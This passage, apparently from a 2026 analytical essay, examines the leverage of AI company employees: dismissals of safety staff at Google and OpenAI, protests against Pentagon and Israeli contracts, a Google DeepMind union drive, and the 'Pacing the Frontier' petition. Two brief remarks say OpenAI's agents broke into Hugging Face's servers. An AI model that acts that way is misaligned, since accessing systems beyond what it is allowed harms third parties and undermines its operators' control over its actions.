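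Google's attempt to keep its name off the paper failed badly. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at a conference in March 2021, with Mitchell listed under a joke name, and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models. The conference suspended Google's sponsorship, and a few academics refused the company's money. Google lost some of its standing among people who study the social effects of AI, and Mitchell went to work for Hugging Face.

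There is no sign of a financial loss. Revenue at Google's parent, Alphabet, rose 41 percent in 2021, although advertising was recovering from the pandemic, which would have hidden any small effect. In 2024 Google again fired objectors, this time staff who had protested against a government contract. Its executives apparently concluded that they could bear the consequences, or that giving way would be worse.

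### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner belonged to the Superalignment team and was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman the previous autumn. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the dismissals followed an internal power struggle. The timing makes retaliation plausible, but the struggle would also have made executives more alert to real leaks.

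Aschenbrenner gave his account in a podcast interview two months later. He said he had written a memo calling OpenAI's defences against theft by foreign governments badly inadequate, and had shared it with some directors. He said the alleged leak was a document about preparing for AGI, which he had checked for sensitive material and then sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal and that it disagreed with many of his claims. As in Balesni's case, the employee said he had removed confidential details before sharing the document, and neither he nor the company published it for others to judge.

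OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, one of its top safety executives, after she opposed an "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. The firing became public in February 2026. According to CNN's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI's stated reason was that she had discriminated against a male employee. Beiermeister called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI said her dismissal had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

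An accusation of discrimination is especially hard for outsiders to assess. The company has a duty to protect the person who complained, so it has a good reason to withhold the evidence even if the complaint is sound, but that secrecy also protects the company if the complaint was unfounded. Beiermeister's firing shows only that her senior position did not protect her, which weakens the idea that rank makes an objector safe.

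### Why lasting losses are hard to detect

Publicity is easy to measure. Within a day of the letter by Korbak and colleagues, several national news organisations had covered it, and OpenAI had issued a statement and released an internal memo. It is harder to tell whether the company also lost talent, because that requires estimating how many people would have left anyway.

Suppose a safety division of 100 people normally loses 15 a year, or about four a quarter. A controversial firing then causes two extra people to leave, so six leave in the next three months. If people normally leave independently, six or more would leave in roughly one of every six quarters without any controversy. An outsider who saw six departures couldn't tell whether the firing had caused any of them. Yet losing those two extra people could matter a great deal if they ran the most important tests.

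The problem is worse at OpenAI because so much happens there at once. The safety staff who left in mid-2024 could have been reacting to Aschenbrenner's dismissal, to the resignations of Sutskever and Jan Leike, or to the end of the Superalignment team. The Next Web reported that in April 2026 the company lost its product chief, its enterprise technology chief and the head of its video system, Sora, on a single day, and no dismissed objector was involved.

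Even a resignation letter may not establish why someone left. In the week that Beiermeister's firing became public, CNN reported that OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig had resigned over the company's plans for advertising, and that two co-founders had left xAI within 24 hours. Because of the timing, Hitzig's resignation could be mistaken for a response to Beiermeister's firing.

Lost recruits are even harder to count, since people who decide not to apply leave no record. OpenAI could compare the share of safety candidates who accepted its offers before and after October 2026, but it would have to adjust for changes in pay and for rivals' offers. Lost revenue is probably small, because most customers choose a model for its price and quality, and few would know who had tested it. A government or a bank that relies on a company's safety promises might care more, though it would probably ask for evidence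 about the model before it asked about personnel.

### The dismissals that nobody hears about

Any list of public disputes is a biased sample. Some executives decide not to fire an objector because they expect a revolt, and those decisions never reach the news. Other companies dismiss an objector quietly and avoid a dispute by paying for an agreement. A few objectors leave before anybody fires them.

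The resulting bias can run in either direction. Suppose a company has 100 objectors, and dismissing any one of them would bring it $60 million in benefits. Firing 50 of them would cost $120 million each, so the company keeps those 50 and fires the rest. Of those it fires, 40 sign agreements and stay quiet, at a cost of $15 million each, and ten go public, at a cost of $40 million each.

A newspaper reader sees only the ten public cases and concludes that firing an objector costs $40 million. The average for all 50 dismissals is $20 million, but it would have been $70 million if the company had fired all 100 objectors. The public cases therefore overstate the cost of actual dismissals and understate how much the threat of a costly dispute protects employees.

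For the same reason, Google's and OpenAI's survival of these disputes doesn't prove that objectors lack leverage. Executives who judge the risks well fire people whose loss won't seriously harm the company. If Google had kept a hundred other critics because losing them would have hurt the company too much, the public record would look the same as it does now. The record does show that fame, seniority and a lot of support from colleagues are sometimes not enough to prevent a firing.

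Good evidence would have to come from inside the companies. An auditor could examine every serious objection over several years, including those that ended quietly, and compare the objectors' later careers with those of similar colleagues. Companies could publish how many safety staff they dismiss and how many agreements requiring silence they sign, without naming anyone. None of the public disputes at Google or OpenAI has produced figures like these.

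### What silence is worth to managers

Korbak and colleagues wrote that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work with outsiders as they used to. Wang wrote on X that remaining staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next". Both statements are plausible, but the three had already left, and they have a reason to portray the dismissals as harmful. Current employees could confirm a chilling effect, but if it exists they will be reluctant to describe it.

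A chilling effect can also arise without a firing. Daniel Kokotajlo complained of one at OpenAI and told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish. A fall in critical papers after October 2026 might therefore result from the dismissals, stricter review or employees' wish to protect their shares. An anonymous survey asking staff whether they had recently kept a concern to themselves would be more informative than a count of those papers, especially if OpenAI had asked the same question before the firings.

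Some of this silence is useful to managers, and legitimate. OpenAI said that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", and if a dismissal stops someone from passing on the design of an unreleased model, the public may benefit too. But staff who don't know which act led to the dismissal will avoid many harmless ones. Clear rules would deter leaks while discouraging fewer warnings, which is why the three asked for them.

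Firing an objector can make a serious fault much more likely to go unreported, even if some of the remaining employees are still willing to speak up. If three employees independently notice the same fault in a model, and each has a 60 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 6 percent. If a colleague's dismissal lowers each person's chance of reporting it to 30 percent, the chance that nobody does rises to about 34 percent. It could be higher still, because people are more likely to keep quiet when they see others doing so.

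In that example, the number of reports also falls by half, including reports of faults that turn out to be harmless. Executives notice the drop in reports immediately but learn about a missed fault only if something goes wrong, perhaps years later. The harm may also fall on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. A company that considers only harm to itself will therefore value internal warnings at less than they are worth to everyone.

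Outside evaluators could replace some of the lost warnings, because OpenAI can't fire them as it can an employee and they can publish at least part of what they find. But they have limited time and access, so they rely on staff to tell them where to look. An employee who believes Korbak lost his job for the way he talked to METR will be careful about what to tell the evaluators who arrived in November.

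## Employee campaigns against military and government contracts

Since 2018, staff at AI companies have repeatedly asked their employers to stop selling to militaries, or to limit how militaries use the technology. Google gave way the first time, over the Pentagon's Project Maven. By 2026 AI researchers were scarcer and better paid, yet Google signed a broader military contract despite objections from hundreds of employees.

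### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to analyse drone video with AI. Google signed an 18-month contract that September, and its involvement became public the following March. In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building "warfare technology". They warned that Maven would damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent, according to an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). Fortune (2018) reported that at least a dozen employees resigned, and The Intercept (2018) reported that more than 700 academics signed a letter of their own.

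On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that there would be no follow-on contract. Leaks described by The Intercept (2019) showed that executives had seen the potential for a contract worth $250 million a year, which could lead to other defence work. A dozen resignations could not have cost Google that much. Its executives may have expected more people to leave, worried about customers and recruits, or doubted that the larger contract would ever come. They could also give way without breaking an agreement, by letting the existing contract expire.

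Google conceded less than the signers had asked for. It kept working on Maven until March 2019, and American forces used its algorithms in Afghanistan. It published AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms, but it did not promise to give up other military work. Belfield noted that Google also dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud contract, in October 2018.

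After Google left Maven, other companies took over the work. Microsoft and Amazon stepped in, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), which draws on a history of Maven by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that another company maintained the algorithms until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and ended the work. Palantir, which had supplied software to American forces in Afghanistan, began building a platform for Maven in 2018, and the military eventually adopted it. Its Pentagon business had seemed to be winding down, and a member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

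American forces later used Palantir's platform to find Russian targets for Ukraine, up to 267 in one day. They reportedly used it again in the 2026 war with Iran.

### The Israeli contract and Google's weapons pledge

In 2021 Google and Amazon signed a $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Protests by Google staff grew during the war in Gaza, and in April 2024 some employees held sit-ins at offices in New York and California. Google kept the contract and, according to Lovely in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*, fired about 50 protesters. The company said they had disrupted work, while the organisers said that some of them had not taken part in the sit-ins.

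In February 2025 Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, denied that this was a compromise made to keep pursuing advanced AI. He cited geopolitical uncertainty and said companies needed to work with governments because nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

DeepMind's founders had tried to prevent military use by contract. Lovely recounts that they sold the company to Google in 2014 after turning down a Facebook offer worth twice as much, because Facebook would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to a board and to keep DeepMind's technology away from militaries. The board met once, in 2015. In 2017 the founders tried to separate DeepMind from Google. Google responded by raising pay for them and their staff, and the founders stayed. Their leverage was greatest before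 the sale, when they could still choose another buyer.

### Anthropic's refusal and the court rulings

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic already supplied its Claude models for classified work, under terms that banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept the new language, and it refused on the 26th, according to a timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported that refusing put a $200 million contract at risk. Officials had also said they might force the company to hand over the technology, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

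The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (DW). The dispute was therefore partly about who should set the limits, but the two sides also disagreed about what the law allowed. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the government could legally buy private data about citizens and use AI to build profiles of them. He said the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about analysing data acquired in bulk, though his is the only public account of that offer.

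On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Anthropic's executives decided to refuse, and there is no public evidence that their staff forced them to. They may have expected researchers to leave if they accepted, since some had joined because of the company's stance on safety. The dispute mattered to employees elsewhere mainly because it showed their own executives how refusing could hurt a company.

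Courts have disagreed about the punishment. A federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the department's decision two to one. Employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, according to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

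Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

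### The staff letters and the deals of 2026

In early 2026, nearly 1,000 Google employees and more than 100 OpenAI employees signed a joint letter opposing the Pentagon's use of their companies' models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Anthropic had refused to allow these uses of its own models.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful use" terms, although it had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's limits. At least one senior employee resigned, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman apologised for what he called a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The objectors partly succeeded, but customers were also complaining, so it is hard to tell how much the staff contributed.

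In April, more than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai not to make the company's AI available for classified work. Within days, Google signed a deal with the Pentagon covering "any lawful purpose." An anonymous Google DeepMind researcher said that the letter eventually gathered about 1,000 signatures, and that many colleagues had not heard of the deal because Google never clearly announced it. In an internal memo, the company said it "proudly" worked with the military. SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Reflection also reached agreements with the Pentagon.

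Google's contract says that its technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the terms "shameful" and wrote that Google could not veto any use and had agreed to change its safety filters at the government's request.

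Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance, although unpublished clauses might weaken it. OpenAI had also faced more public criticism. Pressure may have won OpenAI better terms, but comparing two contracts, one of them partly secret, provides only weak evidence of that.

Some people left, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind. She took sick leave and holiday starting the day after Google announced its Pentagon deal, then resigned in October. She told Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that she could not stay at a company that was going to help kill people.

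Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising DeepMind. Google said in November that it would ease this clause for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). The publicity may have won a change to employment terms, a much smaller concession for Google than ending a military contract.

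### The Google DeepMind union

Staff at Google DeepMind in London have tried to build a lasting organisation around their objections. In spring 2026, those who belonged to the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, which would give a union the right to bargain for staff. Only CWU members voted, and the union has not published how many took part. On 5 May, the members asked Google to recognise the CWU and another union, Unite, as representatives of about 1,000 people.

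*UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes four demands. The organisers wanted Google to stop the American and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore the pledge it had removed in 2025, create an independent ethics body, and give each employee the right to refuse work on moral grounds.

They said they were considering protests and "research strikes" if Google refused. In a research strike, employees would put off work that they expected to improve a major product such as Gemini, but keep making smaller updates to avoid detection. Managers would find this hard to punish, because good researchers often go months without a breakthrough. But if managers can't detect a strike, they may blame slow progress on bad luck and see no reason to negotiate. The organisers would have to announce the strike to put pressure on Google, and managers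 would then start looking for the people involved.

Google rejected voluntary union recognition on 19 May but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's public mediation service, according to the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). The CWU's national officer for technology said managers had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

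On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a government body that can order a ballot if it finds enough support among staff (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026). Google would have to respect the result. Another union, Prospect, had just gained the right to recruit at Google's British offices, according to Stan's *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (2026).

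By the start of December, staff were still waiting to vote, and Google had not announced that it would grant any of the four demands. The union would represent 1,200 staff, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), and two organisers told Steinhorn they hoped more than half would vote. Google argues that even if staff win the vote, they can bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday, not over which contracts the company accepts. A union could still make objections harder to ignore, because its members would have elected representatives and a way to organise collective action.

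Steinhorn's sources thought they had unusual leverage, since their skills are scarce and DeepMind has had no layoffs in years. Liguori said AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models, but added that the staff were not close to striking.

### What changed after Maven

Fewer people signed the letters of 2026 than signed in 2018, at least at Google. The 4,000 who signed in 2018 were nearly 6 percent of the 70,000 employees that Alphabet, Google's parent, had then, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Thousands of Google employees asked CEO Sundar Pichai to stop providing AI*. The later letters each drew at most about 1,000 Google signatures, from a much larger workforce. Yet in July 2026 union leaders delivered a petition with 4,500 signatures asking for protection from layoffs (ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections*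 (2026)). Staff were still willing to sign petitions, but more of them signed to protect jobs. Many may also have known nothing about the military deal.

Military work has become more valuable. In 2018, executives hoped Maven would bring in $250 million a year. According to Kraus, the Pentagon's latest budget request includes $58.5 billion for command and control systems that use AI and $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. AI companies will receive only part of that money, but a company that refuses one contract may now lose its chance at many others.

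Refusing government contracts has also become politically dangerous. The invented figures from earlier assume that rejecting staff demands does $100 million of reputational harm, that each departure costs $20 million, and that executives see a 50% chance that a threat to resign is real. On those figures, a company would drop a $200 million contract if more than 10 researchers threatened to resign. If dropping the contract also put $2 billion of other business at risk, more than 210 would have to threaten to resign. Very few of those who signed the 2026 letters are known to have resigned, so executives had little reason to expect departures on that scale.

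Google's managers were also more committed to military work in 2026 than in 2018. Google had historically avoided most military work, and in 2018 Greene was trying to build a new business against that tradition. By 2026 the company had dropped its pledge and was defending military work as a matter of national security. Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune that the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018. Some employees might sign a letter if enough colleagues did, but it is now harder for them to see how many have.

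She also said that cost-cutting and layoffs had weakened staff. That probably applies more to Google's ordinary engineers than to DeepMind's researchers, whom rivals would still be eager to hire. However, most of those rivals now sell to the Pentagon too.

Another difference is that Gemini is a general-purpose model that Google sells to everyone. Once it exists, staff who refuse to help the military can slow its improvement but cannot withdraw it. Belfield suggested in 2020 that employees might be veto players, meaning that the government and company managers could not expand military AI without their agreement. He thought managers and officials had been unprepared for staff to take part in the decision. In 2026 both groups expected objections and went ahead, so Google's employees had no veto and at most some influence.

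The appeals court's ruling on Anthropic could further weaken employees' leverage. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A government with that concern could also worry that a supplier's staff might strike. It may then prefer companies with weaker unions, or demand contracts like those Abdalla described, which bar suppliers from cancelling in response to employee protests.

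### What a refusal achieves when a rival takes the work

People who think refusing is pointless often cite Palantir. After Google left Maven, the programme grew anyway, and the work went to Palantir, which depends less on public opinion. If a rival is ready to start at once, does the job equally well and is no more careful, a refusal changes little except who gets paid. Most of the objectors' replies dispute one of those conditions.

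A handover takes time. Maven lost Google's help in March 2019 and lost the company maintaining Google's algorithms a year later. Palantir's $91.2 million Maven contract began only in September 2020, according to Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*. The delay was probably shorter than these dates suggest, because Palantir was already building its platform and the military was using Maven at more than 60 sites in 2018.

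Delay is useful if lawmakers or the public use the time to set rules, but it can also do harm. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that they would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Better software might have spotted the civilians. But the claim comes from someone who worked on Maven, the project's early detections were wrong more than half the time, and nobody can test what a faster programme would have done. A Google engineer who had opposed the project told Manson that people always say such tools will save lives without specifying how.

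A substitute may also be worse or more expensive. Before the dispute, the Pentagon used Claude in classified settings through Maven, and it allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which suggests that it could not replace them immediately. Lovely reported that by May the hacking abilities of Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model had made the government more dependent on the company, and that both sides were seeking a settlement. A supplier's refusal disrupts the government much more when that supplier is well ahead of its competitors than when several are equally good.

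Lovely's main answer is that one refusal can encourage others. The joint letter supports this, since its signers adopted the two limits that Anthropic had defended. Google's 2018 pledge also kept some kinds of work off limits for almost seven years. However, executives at other companies saw the government punish Anthropic, and that may have encouraged them to sign contracts.

A joint refusal would keep rivals from taking the work, but it is hard to achieve because the government needs only one willing supplier. Suppose Anthropic and the seven companies that signed each had an 80 percent chance of refusing, and each decided independently. The chance that all eight would refuse is only about 17 percent. If only four of them made models good enough for the job, the chance that all four would refuse is 41 percent. Staff can improve these odds by coordinating across companies, because each group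 becomes more willing to refuse when it expects the others to do the same. The companies may have to be more careful than their staff about coordinating, since an agreement between competitors to boycott a customer could break competition law.

The joint letter came closest to this, but its signers, more than 100 people at OpenAI and nearly 1,000 at Google, were too few to stop either company. They also stated their opposition without promising to resign. A stronger version would be a pledge to resign that takes effect only when a set number of people at every major supplier have signed, so that nobody has to give up a job over work that a rival would immediately take on.

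### The case against staff vetoes

Some critics think staff should not be able to block defence work even if they have the power to. They argue that in a democracy, voters elect the government, which directs the armed forces and answers to courts and the legislature. If a few hundred researchers can decide which tools an army may have, they hold a public power that no voter gave them. The Pentagon's chief spokesman called the department's terms "common-sense" and said Anthropic's limits could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. Amodei himself said the Department of War makes military decisions, not private companies.

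The objectors also may not represent their colleagues. More than 94 percent of Alphabet's employees did not sign the Maven letter. Some were surely afraid to, but others must have disagreed with it or not cared. The 98 percent vote at DeepMind included only people who had already chosen to join a union. A ballot of all the London staff would show more clearly what they want, but most of them cannot vote in American elections, and they would be trying to restrict the American military. However, people outside the United States also live with the results of American wars.

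Leverage also depends on scarce skills, which have no connection to the merits of a cause. The researchers who can press Google to leave a military contract could equally press it to accept one that most voters oppose. People who think staff should have this power because they agree with the current objectors might not think so if the staff wanted the opposite.

Many supporters of military AI argue that a refusal could help a worse government. Manson's history describes American officers and officials who feared that their country was unprepared for a war with China. If researchers in one country refuse to work on weapons and researchers in the other are not free to refuse, military power might shift towards the less free country. The shift would be smaller if another supplier could do the work.

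The argument that refusing government work is pointless is hard to reconcile with the argument that it is undemocratic. If another company can easily take the work, the refusal has not stopped the elected government from doing anything. The democratic objection is strongest when there is no good substitute, which is also when staff have the most leverage.

### Conscience and professional responsibility

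Objectors can reply that refusing to work is different from controlling policy. The government can still hire another company, build the system itself or ask lawmakers for the power to compel a supplier. An elected government has authority over the armed forces, but that does not oblige every engineer to work on every lawful project. Companies also turn down customers for commercial reasons, and the executives who make those decisions are unelected, just as their employees are.

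Voters also may not have approved everything that "any lawful purpose" allows. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies may buy data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance even though several laws seem to forbid it. Lawmakers wrote those laws before AI could combine scattered records about millions of people. A defender of the Pentagon can answer that Congress should update outdated laws. But legislation may take years, and the anonymous DeepMind researcher worried that permissive contracts signed now would be hard to tighten once models became more capable.

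Employees can have moral reasons to refuse work even when refusing changes nothing. The Maven signers wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. On this view, a person who helps build a targeting system shares responsibility for how an army uses it, even if someone else would have built it. Similarly, under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, doctors should not take part in executions, even where they are legal. The rule has not abolished the death penalty, but it lets doctors keep to the purpose of their profession.

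AI researchers do not have a professional body with that authority, and they disagree about military work far more than doctors do about executions. But they know how their systems fail. When Maven's software first reached special operations forces in Somalia, the operators found it useless and disconnected it. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons partly because today's models are not reliable enough. A researcher who gives that warning provides expertise that elected officials need, and the officials can still overrule the advice.

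The argument from conscience supports some of the DeepMind employees' demands better than others. An individual right to refuse work leaves colleagues free to do it, so objectors need to speak only for themselves. Ending Google's military contracts would also bind employees who consider defending a democracy a moral duty, so it needs a stronger justification than one person's conscience.

However, an individual right to opt out is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. In 2018 an engineer could ask to be kept off Maven, but a researcher who improves Gemini's reasoning today improves it for both hospitals and the Pentagon, and Google cannot easily separate the two. Liguori had started at DeepMind working on ways to route electricity more efficiently, and she still decided that she could stop contributing only by leaving.

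## Public warnings and petitions about the pace of AI development

Demands to slow down are among the most expensive staff demands for a company to meet, because a company that slows its research may lose customers of every kind to a faster rival, rather than the one customer it loses by turning down a military contract. Suppose delaying a new model by six months would cost a company $5 billion. Under the invented figures used earlier, more than 490 researchers would have to threaten to resign before the company gave way.

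In July 2026 more than twice that number signed a statement about the pace of AI development. But they addressed their request to the US government and did not threaten to resign, and several of their bosses signed too.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that once AI systems do AI research, capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. It said that society might need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Its signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

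They did not list the tools. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) discusses two possible tools: a cap on the computing power a company may use for AI research, and a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help build the next one. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo has run since leaving OpenAI.

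The signers wanted the option to slow down in case AI outran the people building it, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Some journalists made the request sound stronger. In ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), CNN reported that staff had urged the government to slow development. A mild request is easier to sign than a strong one, so the number of names is a poor guide to how many employees would support an immediate slowdown.

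The statement had 1,134 verified signatures on 28 July, its first day, and 1,171 by the next day. Of the signers, 394 worked at OpenAI, about a third of the total but no more than about a tenth of OpenAI's staff.

Many signers were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer signed, as did the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind and the chief scientist of Meta's AI division. Most of these people help decide how fast their own companies work.

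Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the world might one day have to control the pace of AI development. It hoped to work on the tools for doing so with other companies and open-source developers, with the US government in charge. Google made no official comment at first, although two weeks earlier Demis Hassabis had proposed an American-led international body that could slow the industry if necessary. Huxiu contrasts this support with a 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Elon Musk and other outsiders led that campaign, and no central figure at a leading AI company joined it.

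### The case against a coordinated slowdown

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the opposite view within a day of the petition. In a *Wall Street Journal* article, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety" (quoted in Battelle, *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, 2026). He thought spreading powerful AI widely was safer than letting a few institutions control it. He made the same case that week in an open letter and a *New York Times* interview, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg's AI media blitz* (2026).

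By September, Sam Altman, Amodei and Musk had all called for pacing AI development (Yank-Jacobs, *Mark Zuckerberg’s race to the bottom*, 2026). Zuckerberg still disagreed, saying each company was responsible for making its own technology safe (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also said competition would push companies to do so. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

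Competition gives companies a reason to avoid harming their own customers, but less reason to avoid harming others, such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents harmed. Zuckerberg's worry about central control is harder to answer, because whoever decides how fast AI may develop also influences which companies can compete. Huxiu reports that some academics and people in the industry suspected the leading companies of wanting new rules because they were losing ground. The opponents had commercial interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when companies are racing.

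### What an executive's signature means

An executive who signs a petition has not necessarily given way to staff. Pacing the Frontier did not commit any company to do anything, so very slight pressure, or none at all, would have been enough to get an executive to endorse it.

Executives and staff may have wanted the same thing. For example, two companies might each expect to make $10 billion if both race and $12 billion if both slow down, because slower development makes a disastrous accident less likely. If only one slowed down, it would make $3 billion and its rival would make $15 billion. Each company makes more by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would welcome a rule that slowed them equally. An executive in this position can sincerely ask the government for such a rule and keep racing until it exists.

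An insincere executive could behave the same way. Asking the government to act makes an executive look cautious, and if the government does nothing, the company carries on as before and can blame officials. Sincere and insincere executives would differ in what they did before any rule existed. John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like AI companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, even before the government got involved.

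Meta is a better test of staff leverage than Anthropic or OpenAI because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the petition. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed it anyway, as did its director of alignment and risk and a vice president for AI research. Such people are very hard to replace, but Zuckerberg repeated his position seven weeks later. None of them had threatened to act if he refused, so this shows only that their public disagreement was not enough to change the company's position.

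The petition may still have made later pressure easier. Schulman wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does too. In the threshold model, a researcher at OpenAI might be willing to join a stronger campaign if 300 colleagues did. That researcher can now see that 394 care about the issue, though it is uncertain how many of them would go further. At Anthropic, signing carried so little risk that some employees may have signed because the chief executive had.

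### Three resignations

Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026, months before the petition. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He mentioned Anthropic only vaguely, made no specific accusation, and did not say why he was leaving, which left the company little to answer. It thanked him for his research but told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards.

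Zoë Hitzig, who had spent two years at OpenAI, objected to the company's plans for advertising in a *New York Times* essay. People had told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and religious beliefs because they thought they were talking to a program with no ulterior motive, and she feared that advertising would lead OpenAI to use this information to manipulate them. Her complaint was about how OpenAI made money, so it is weak evidence of staff pressure over the pace of AI development.

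Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic on 8 September, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were more focused on beating each other and foreign competitors than on safety. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in an interview for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

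Coxon had done research at the two companies for three years, but had worked at Anthropic for only four months. He gave up his shares ten weeks before the company's stock began trading. Someone who didn't mean the warning would have had little reason to do that, so it is evidence that he was sincere, though not that he was right.

Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction could happen within the next few years. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei had long written about the dangers of AI himself, so acknowledging them was probably safer for Hubinger and Marks than attacking one of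 his decisions.

### Gaining an audience and losing a seat

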